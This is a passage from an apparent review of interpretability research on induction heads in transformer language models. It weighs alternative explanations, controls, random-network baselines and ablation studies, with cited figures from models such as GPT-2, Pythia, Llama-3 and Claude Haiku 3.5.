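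D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, explain how one circuit can combine several context lengths. They consider chains in which the next token depends on the last k tokens. The first layer copies the previous k tokens to each position, and the second compares the current context with every earlier one. If m of the k tokens match, the token that followed the earlier context receives attention in proportion to

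e^(βm)

where β is a number that the model can learn. With a very large β, only complete matches count, and the head simply counts what followed them. With a smaller β, partial matches also contribute.

Suppose the last two tokens are A B. The pair A B occurred once before, followed by C, and B occurred four other times, each time followed by D. If we ignore positions where nothing matches, C receives a weight of e^(2β) and D a total weight of 4e^β. C gets 65% of the attention when β = 2 but only 40% when β = 1, so D gets more in the second case. A single head can therefore make predictions that look like three-token counting in one context and two-token counting in another.

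A start token gives the model another way to avoid relying too heavily on a few examples. Attention to it adds the same small amount to every token's probability, much as if the model had seen each possible continuation a few extra times. Using two-token contexts and a vocabulary of five, D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained transformers used partial matches when there was no start token. When there was a start token, the models relied on it if different contexts were unrelated, and also used partial matches if contexts with the same last token tended to have similar continuations. An ordinary two-layer transformer with an MLP layer learned the same kind of attention.

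A head can therefore make the best possible prediction and still get a low induction score. Suppose all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance and the context contains one complete match. If the circuit counts only complete matches, the head predicts best by putting 1/6 of its attention on the token that followed the match and 5/6 on the start token. This head would score 0.17 on an induction test. Models trained on text have learned different expectations about repetition, so this number does not apply to them, but a moderate score can reflect either cautious estimation or weak matching.

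Token frequency is an alternative explanation to induction, because a model can use it without matching the current token to earlier ones or keeping track of order. A count of which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current token doesn't compete with induction in this way, because an induction head can produce exactly this count by attending to all of those followers. Showing that a head tracks token pairs therefore doesn't rule out induction.

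Even when the count of earlier token pairs predicts the output, it doesn't show how the model produces it. Recurrent models without attention heads also favour tokens that followed the current token earlier in the sequence, so they must use another mechanism. An attention head might also use only the most recent match. The sequence A B X A B Y A C Z A distinguishes this from counting, because B followed A most often but C followed it most recently.

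### Counts from the training data

Counts from the training data are a more serious alternative explanation, because a model that uses them needs only the last few tokens of the context. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how many of a model's predictions such counts can describe. He built rules from up to seven preceding tokens, each of which a rule could keep, drop or replace with a wildcard. For "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed this exact phrase in the training data, another looks up what followed "the dog", and a third looks up what followed "the" and "dog" with any one word between them.

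For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. For a 160-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the chosen rule and the model agreed on the most likely token in 78% of cases, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

These high figures overstate how well the rules work, because Nguyen selected the best of up to 378 rules after seeing what the model predicted. A simple method that always uses the longest available context agreed with the TinyStories model only 56.7% of the time. When Nguyen used the same kind of count but chose the best context length for each prediction, agreement rose to 65.6%, so choosing after the fact added about nine percentage points. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, because they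 give no way to predict which rule will fit.

As training progressed, predictions first moved closer to rules with short contexts, then away from them and towards rules with longer contexts. Edelman and colleagues found a similar progression, but the counts here come from the training data rather than the current sequence.

Random tokens largely rule out this explanation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. TinyStories has 480 million tokens, so it would cover less than a fifth of those pairs even if every neighbouring pair were different. Larger training sets contain more of the pairs by chance, but one random token usually does not strongly predict another.

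When A first appears, in the first copy of the block, the probability of B reflects whatever the model learned about the pair in training, so the increase at the second A must come from something in the sequence.

Tests with real words need more care. After "cat dog", a model might favour "cat" because the two words often occur together. Using the same two query words in both ABA and ABB prompts helps to exclude this explanation, because the correct answer is "cat" for ABA and "dog" for ABB, while a fixed association would favour the same word in both.

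### Repetition in the training data

Repetition also complicates claims about which training texts produce induction heads. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each text in a section of Pythia's training data strengthened these heads. They then retrained models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when the heads form, either removing the most influential texts (at most 10% of the texts) or repeating them.

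Removing these texts delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form faster. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had little effect, so the size of the change in the data does not explain the result.

A comparison with random texts does not rule out plain repetition as the explanation. The most influential texts included XML, LaTeX, database entries and meaningless repeated strings, so they probably contained far more repeated token pairs than random texts do. A stricter control would use texts with just as many repeated pairs but low influence estimates. If these made the heads form equally fast, the method would only have been selecting for repetition.

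Plain repetition may not be the whole explanation. Aoyama and colleagues found that a larger share of sequences with repeated pairs made induction heads stronger but did not significantly change when they formed, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiments the influential texts sped up the heads' formation. The two studies are hard to compare, though, because Aoyama and colleagues varied the data throughout training, while Chen and colleagues changed it only in the period when the heads form.

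Artificial texts had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues used a language model to identify patterns in the 2,000 most influential texts and write programs that generated more texts with those patterns. Adding these texts raised the final induction score by 10–16% in all four models, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest. Because the added texts imitate repetitive ones, this result also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from repeated pairs alone.

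### Untrained networks

A component can look meaningful even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks used to find features, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both trained models and ones with random weights.

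A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature based on texts that activated it. Heap and colleagues scored each explanation by having a language model use it to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. They scored 100 features for each autoencoder.

They compared the trained models with several alternatives:

- models with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
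- models with new random weights but the original embeddings and unembeddings
- models as they were at the very start of training
- trained models in which every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding

In the largest model, the explanation scores for the first three alternatives overlapped with those for the trained model. Only the version with new embeddings at every occurrence scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, so the scores were useful in some settings.

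The difference between the controls suggests that a feature that responds to "weather" is easy to find and explain in a random network because each token usually still enters as the same vector every time. New embeddings at each occurrence destroy this consistency. Heap and colleagues also found that in trained models, each feature's activity was spread over more tokens in later layers, while features in random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

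A good explanation score is therefore weak evidence that a feature detects repetition or alternation. A researcher would also need to check that the feature responds to the same pattern with new tokens, and that features in a randomised network do not. Heap and colleagues tested averages over many features, so their results do not mean that all features of trained models are artefacts. Some individual features may depend on complex learned computations.

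Random weights provide a baseline for attention heads too. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) classified heads without giving the model any input. They multiplied a head's output-value matrices by the embedding and the unembedding to get a table of how strongly each token raises the logit of every token in the vocabulary. A head that copies should have high values for tokens paired with themselves, while a head that links countries to capitals should have a high value for France paired with Paris.

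For GPT-2 XL and several other models, the usual test was whether the expected token was among the ten with the highest values. A head counted as performing an operation if it passed this test for at least 15% of the word pairs in a test set. This threshold was chosen after comparing the results with those for randomly initialised heads.

Random heads are a better baseline here than random guessing, because a random head might happen to raise the same few tokens for every input. If the test set has only a few different answers, as when the task is to replace nouns with pronouns, such a head could be right for many of the pairs. Random guessing would put a particular token in the top ten of 50,000 only 0.02% of the time, so almost any threshold looks strict by comparison.

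Elhelo and Geva also removed heads to test their classifications. In one model, removing the heads they had classified as linking countries to capitals lowered accuracy on that task from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 95%.

For induction heads, checkpoints from early in training provide a baseline, as random networks do. In the Pythia models that Chen and colleagues studied, induction scores began at around 0.1 and later rose to between 0.4 and 0.5. Uniform attention would give about 0.05 on their short blocks, roughly half the early scores, so it is safer to measure the baseline than to calculate it.

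### Sequences and controls

For each explanation, the table lists an input that distinguishes it from the original reading, and it gives the comparison a researcher needs to make.

| Explanation | Distinguishing sequence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | Blocks of random length, or a random gap between copies | Score of the best fixed-lag rule on the same sequences |
| Token presence | A B C D, then C A D B | Loss on the shuffled copy against loss on an intact copy |
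| Token identity | A B A B, B A B A and C D C D | Every token fills every role equally often |
| Token frequency in the context | A B A B A C A, where frequency favours A and pair counts favour B | Predictions from frequency alone |
| Matching one token or two | A B C X B D A B, where matching two tokens favours C | Logits of C and D |
| Pair counts or the most recent match | A B X A B Y A C Z A, where counts favour B and recency favours C | Logits of B and C with the order of the followers varied |
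| Training-data counts | A repeated block of random tokens | Probability of the same follower in the first copy |
| Plain repetition in the training texts | Training texts with equally many repeated pairs but low estimated influence | Speed at which induction heads form with each set of texts |
| Structure that exists without training | The same inputs in a network with random weights | Scores from randomised networks and early checkpoints |

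## Whether the response carries over to ordinary text and matters to the model

A head with an induction score of 0.9 on random tokens may do something else on most tokens of ordinary text. Even if it performs induction there, the model may not depend on it, because other components can supply the same information. Researchers can record the head's activity on real text to check what it does, but they have to remove or alter the head to find out whether the model depends on it.

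### Induction heads on natural and repeated text

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compared the heads of GPT-2 small on natural and repeated text. They began by working out what each head does on average. Over about 2 million tokens of web text, they recorded how much attention a token s pays to a token t when t is present, W(s, t), and the average vector that the head collects from t, written μ(t). If each token occurs only once in the context, the predicted output at a position holding s is

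ẑ = Σ Â(s, t) μ(t), where Â(s, t) = W(s, t) / Σ W(s, t′)

and both sums cover the tokens in the context. The prediction ignores their order. If z is the head's real output, its deviation is

D = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)

This is 0 when the real output points in the predicted direction and 1 when the two are perpendicular.

In the repeated condition, the model received passages of web text twice, and positions were sampled from the second copy. Because the passages were real text, the comparison separates the effect of repetition from that of unusual random tokens. On natural text, the induction heads' deviations ranked in the lowest third of all heads in the network. On repeated text, heads 5.1, 7.2, 7.10 and 6.9 showed the four largest increases in deviation of all 144 heads, between 0.48 and 0.64. Head 2.7, which carries information about absolute position, showed the largest fall, from 0.395 to 0.166.

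Adler and colleagues attribute the low values to the rarity of such repetition in natural text. An induction head with nothing to match tends to attend to the start of the sequence, which would make its output easy to predict. A low value doesn't mean that the head never performs induction on ordinary text, because the deviation compares the head with its own average, which includes any induction it performs there.

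In the same study, induction heads ranked low only when the researchers compared outputs with the prediction one context at a time. When they first averaged a head's output over all contexts for each token, errors that varied between contexts cancelled out, and induction heads 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10 ranked 9th, 15th and 17th of 144 on natural text.

In Pythia-160m, the averaged score on ordinary text also came to correlate with the induction score on random tokens during training. The correlation was not significant in the first ten checkpoints, reached 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 around the time induction heads form. The heads that begin to match repeated random tokens are therefore often the ones whose behaviour on web text becomes harder to predict from averages. The correlation later declined, which Adler and colleagues attribute to other context-dependent heads developing.

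Repetition also makes a model depend on context far more than ordinary text does. Replacing the output of every head in GPT-2 small with its prediction raised the loss by 9.19 nats on short repeated sequences of random tokens and by 2.36 nats on natural text. Shuffling the context raised the loss by 7.09 nats on the repeated sequences and by 2.53 nats on natural text. Natural text therefore requires the model to use the order of the context, but the size of an effect on a repeated-block sequence is weak evidence of its size on a typical page.

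### A difference that the standard test hides

Heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 small are both strong induction heads by the standard test, but Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that head 5.1 requires a longer match to respond strongly. They varied the number of matching tokens before the expected one in sequences of random tokens. With one matching token, head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7, while head 5.1 scored below 0.3. With two or more, head 5.1 scored above 0.7.

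They then looked for the same difference in text from the training distribution, using passages where at least two tokens recurred, as in A B C … A B. They replaced one token so that only the B still matched. The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The prediction from random tokens therefore held on real text, and editing the text gives more direct evidence of what triggers each head than a correlation would.

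In a standard repeated-block sequence, nearly every position in the second copy comes after at least two matching tokens, so the two heads look alike. In ordinary text, single words recur far more often than longer sequences. Needing longer matches could explain why head 5.1 is missing from the top twenty in the averaged ranking by Adler and colleagues, although it was among the heads that changed most under repetition.

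### Heads with several roles

Even a head that performs induction on real text may also perform other tasks. Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small. For each head, they inspected the ten features with the largest share of their weights from that head. In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, about 90%, seemed to perform at least two different tasks.

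The paper's summary gives this as "at least 90%", which is firmer than the method allows. Ten features may be too few to show what they have in common, so the researchers may have counted a single-purpose head as having several roles. A head with ten similar features could also have other roles that the sample missed. The judgements were also subjective. For one head, 10.2, the researchers checked the result without the autoencoder. They wrote one set of prompts in which the model had to copy a digit and another in which it had to complete a web address. On both sets, removing head 10.2 raised the loss more than removing any other head in layer 10.

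The evidence is more detailed for a head in the second layer of a four-layer attention-only model trained on web text and code. Researchers sorted about 5 million rows of its attention pattern. The head most often attended to the previous few tokens, and in many other rows it attended only to the markers at the start and end of a document. In some contexts it performed induction. In code, it also attended from an indented line break to an earlier one with deeper indentation.

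To find out which of these behaviours mattered, the researchers wrote code prompts for three of them. They forced the head to attend only to the start token at the position where they expected it to act.

| Behaviour | Correct top prediction, intact | Correct top prediction, altered | Mean probability, intact | Mean probability, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
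| Attending to deeper indentation | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous token | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

All three contributed to the predictions, so the label "induction head" would be correct but omit the head's most common behaviour. The prompts came from narrow templates, and the induction prompts used only three pairs of tokens, so the percentages do not describe code in general.

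*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in Anthropic's closed model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified an attention head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary data, the same head also connected the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, and the researchers are fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated.

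Behaviours that look different can also share a description. Luger and colleagues examined a head known for selecting the right option in multiple-choice questions. On ordinary data, it behaved similarly in dialogues and in texts with sentiment labels, attending to content the model had marked as relevant and copying it. They think this is probably one general behaviour but have checked only a handful of examples. The number of roles counted depends on how broadly a researcher defines a role.

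Induction scores have also been calculated on ordinary data instead of repeated random strings, which avoids unnatural input but still counts only exact matches. In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and raised the probability of another line break. It matched the words by sound and then copied the token that followed the earlier one, as an induction head does. Such heads were more common in the middle layers. An induction score would miss what they do with rhymes, translations or related words, whether it was calculated on random tokens or real text.

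### Repeated words in meaningful sentences

A repetition in ordinary text can also be appropriate or redundant, a distinction that random tokens lack. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) studied sentences such as "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or France." The second "France" seems redundant when the sentence stands alone, but it makes sense after a sentence saying that Mary will study either philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France.

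People completing such sentences supplied the repeated word 72.3% of the time after a context like this, and 28.2% of the time after a plain list that mentioned the word twice. Most of the 12 language models tested showed a similar contrast, although models with fewer than 400 million parameters did less well.

Boguraev and colleagues then examined nine heads in Llama-2-7B that earlier work had found important for repeating sentences. The heads attended from the end of the prompt to the second "France" in the first sentence when the context made the repetition appropriate, but not after the plain list. The researchers conclude that the heads attend selectively to words whose repetition the context allows.

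Literal token matching is a simpler explanation that fits the attention patterns equally well. In the first case, the prompt ends in "Germany or", and the earlier sentence contains "Germany or France". A head that matches those two tokens would find "France" without any information about redundancy. The control sentence lists the places as "France, Germany, and Italy, but especially France", which contains no such match. When the researchers changed the earlier phrase to "France or Germany", the heads' attention was much weaker, as expected if they match tokens literally. The order had no significant effect on people.

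A reviewer suggested a control that kept the earlier "or" phrases but dropped the contexts that set them apart. Boguraev and colleagues decided against it because they expected the phrases themselves to suggest two separate contexts. Without this control, we cannot tell whether the change in attention reflects sensitivity to meaning or to the tokens just before the gap. They also recorded the heads' attention without removing any heads.

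Another of their experiments shows that the model's vector for a repeated word carries information about the word's context. They took the vectors for two occurrences of "France", one associated with physics and the other with mathematics, and patched each into a later, ambiguous "France". Each patch raised the probability of the matching subject. A head that copies from one of these positions therefore has access to more than the token's identity, which a test on a block of random tokens can hardly reveal.

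### Removing the heads that score high

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested whether two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, need their induction heads to learn from examples in a prompt. They scored each head on four copies of a random 50-token block and averaged the scores over five blocks. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98. They then used mean ablation to remove the top 1% or 3% of heads, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and about 23 or 69 of the 2,304 heads in InternLM2-20B.

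As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. This rules out the possibility that just any set of heads from those layers would matter as much.

Most tasks were "Foo" and "Bar" labelling tasks like those of Doan and colleagues. The letter patterns were repetition (XHXH), recursion (VDDD) and centre-embedding (XBVBX). In a word task, "Foo" might mean a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table gives the percentage accuracy with ten examples, where guessing gives 50%. In the "blocked" column, the researchers left the top 3% of heads in place but prevented them from attending to certain tokens, as explained below.

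| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3% blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama, centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
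| InternLM2, recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 85.1 |
| InternLM2, centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 60.2 | 54.3 | 70.7 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

Removing the induction heads lowered scores far more than removing random heads from the same layers. The two classes were the same size, so a model that always answered "Bar" would score 50%. These figures therefore avoid the problem with measuring recall on one class alone. Removing the heads lowered Llama's scores on the ten-example word tasks by up to 32.2 points. The loss of up to 18.3 points that Crosbie and Shutova give in their text comes from blocking attention.

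They also used standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether a sentence is subjective. Models can do some of these without examples, so the relevant quantity is the benefit from examples:

benefit = accuracy with ten examples − accuracy with none

In Llama, removing the top 1% of heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% on the subjectivity task, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task, the reduction was 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. These percentages can make a small change look large if the original benefit was small. Hate-speech detection was an exception in Llama, since removing the top 1% of heads did not reduce the benefit much more than removing random heads.

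When the researchers replaced meaningful labels with "Foo" and "Bar", removing the top-scoring 1% of heads lowered Llama's performance by around 20% on the three tasks it could still do. Removing the top 3% lowered it no further, so the heads that mattered for these tasks were in the top 1%.

### What the heads do with the examples

Literal induction cannot solve the labelling tasks. Each example ends with a colon and a label, and the query ends with a colon. A head that matched only the colon would attend to all the earlier labels and copy a mixture of "Foo" and "Bar". In Crosbie and Shutova's example, the highest-scoring head in Llama attended mainly to "Foo", the correct label. From the last part of "grape", it attended to words that had followed other fruits. Crosbie and Shutova describe this as a fuzzy form of induction.

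To test whether this attention matters, they prevented each token from attending to tokens that had followed a token of the same category. Categories included words of the same kind, labels, line breaks and colons. In the letter tasks, they used only the last three. The losses were often close to those from removing the heads, so they conclude that the heads depend mainly on this pattern of attention.

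Blocking the tokens that followed earlier colons prevents the final colon from attending to any label. A head that found the labels in another way, perhaps because it had learned that labels are important, would also lose access to them. The experiment shows that the blocked positions matter to these heads, but not how the heads choose among them. Crosbie and Shutova ran it only on the abstract tasks and note that they did not test whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

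### Separating induction from carrying the task

The main rival explanation involves function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. If a head scores high for induction and also carries task information, removing it takes away both contributions, and a loss of accuracy could come from either one. To separate them, a researcher would have to remove induction heads with low function-vector scores, and then function-vector heads with low induction scores, taking the same number from each layer.

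The two groups may well give different results. In the study of eight-token patterns described earlier, Pinier and colleagues found that removing function-vector heads caused a far larger loss than removing any of the other four kinds they tested. But they did not rank heads by induction score, so their result does not settle which group mattered in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments.

The outcome also depends on how a researcher identifies function-vector heads. Researchers usually use the patching test with scrambled examples, but Adler and colleagues chose the heads whose average output on a task differed most from their expected output on web text. In Gemma-2-2B, the two methods shared only two or three of their top ten heads. Adler and colleagues tested each set by adding its combined output to a prompt without examples. When the task was to name a country's capital, the heads found by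 patching produced the correct answer in 91% of cases and Adler and colleagues' heads in 1%. For translation from English to French, the heads found by patching reached at most 10% and the others 38%.

In GPT-J-6B, the two lists shared four to seven of ten heads, and success rates were similar. A comparison between induction and function-vector heads could therefore depend more on the selection method in one model than in another.

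Function-vector heads can be as hard to notice on ordinary text as induction heads. In Gemma-2-2B, four of the fifteen heads with the most predictable average output on web text were among the ten that deviated most on at least one task, so a researcher who looked only at ordinary text might have dismissed them.

### Why ablations can disagree

Suppose a head writes the vector (10, 1) in half of all contexts and (10, −1) in the other half. Only the second number carries information. Zero ablation replaces the output with (0, 0), a change of about 10, while mean ablation replaces it with (10, 0), a change of 1. If later layers have adapted to the constant 10, zero ablation may badly damage the model even though the head distinguishes only two cases.

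The effect of mean ablation depends on the text used to compute the average. Crosbie and Shutova computed theirs from 500 samples of 3,000 tokens each, made by joining sentences from a dataset of written and spoken English. Ablating with this average removes anything that the heads write on every labelling prompt but not in ordinary sentences, such as a signal that a label should come next. An average over labelling prompts would have preserved that signal. Their scoring reduces the problem because it compares only the probabilities of the possible labels, so a model that became less likely to produce any label could still rank the right one first.

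Blocking attention has a different side effect because a head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight from a blocked token moves to the others. If a head puts 0.8 on a label and 0.1 on each of two other tokens, blocking the label raises the other two to 0.5 each. The head may then write misleading information at full strength, whereas mean ablation would replace its output with a typical one. This could explain why blocking did more damage than removal in InternLM2. Crosbie and Shutova take the same result as evidence that the heads depend on their usual pattern. In Llama, however, blocking attention in the top 3% of heads did less damage than removing those heads.

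The number of heads removed matters too, because the remaining ones may compensate. On the word task with ten examples, removing the top 1% of Llama's heads lowered its score by 3.2 points, but removing the top 3% lowered it by 30. An experiment that stopped at 1% would have suggested that induction heads are nearly irrelevant to this task. Perhaps the next 2% compensated for the loss of the first group, or perhaps they were more important from the start. Removing only the next 2% would help distinguish these possibilities.

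The model may also need several components at once, so a large loss from removing one does not mean that it accounts for most of the model's performance. In experiments by Doan and colleagues, removing induction heads caused large losses, and removing repetition neurons from the feed-forward (MLP) layers caused smaller but still large ones. Losses from separate ablations cannot be added up or treated as each component's share of the performance.

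Crosbie and Shutova cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which removing up to 70% of the attention heads in OPT-66B, guided by estimates of their importance, caused only a minimal decline in performance across various tasks. A few heads could still be essential. The choice of heads for the control group also matters, because removing the heads already known to be least important would make almost any other group stand out.

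### Using artificial inputs with follow-up tests

Ordinary text also has limits as a test, because it mixes behaviours together and may rarely contain the one of interest. Luger and colleagues studied an attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended between names of places and people. Examples from ordinary data suggested that it linked related names, but some did not fit. The researchers therefore wrote sentences claiming that five listed cities were all in a certain country, when one of them was not. In 98% of 185 such sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

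The head's queries and keys showed a matching relation. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and almost 0 with the keys of foreign cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities was positive, so the head's matrices reversed its sign.

The researchers then used this finding to explain a puzzling example from ordinary data. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of the "a". When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the other African countries instead, the median attention was 0.27. They still regard the rule as only part of what the head does, because many ordinary examples did not clearly fit it.

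Controlled inputs can also show that a behaviour is narrower than real examples suggest. When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head that connects the two tokens of a year attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Real examples had suggested that it handled all years from 1000 to 1999.

A similar follow-up for an induction head would start with passages in which words or phrases happen to recur. A researcher can measure the head's attention there, then replace the earlier occurrence with another plausible word and check that the attention disappears. Replacing words elsewhere should have much less effect. Kissane and colleagues made a narrower edit, using a random token to shorten the match without removing it. Looking at positions where nothing recurs would show what else the head does.

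The ablation should use the same passages and report the loss separately for positions with and without a repeat. Suppose repeats occur at 1% of positions, and removing a head raises the loss by 2 nats there and has no effect elsewhere. The average increase is only 0.02 nats, which would be easy to dismiss even though the head is very important at the repeats. If removing random heads from the same layers does not cause a similar increase at those positions, and the result holds under more than one kind of ablation, there is good evidence that the model uses the head there.
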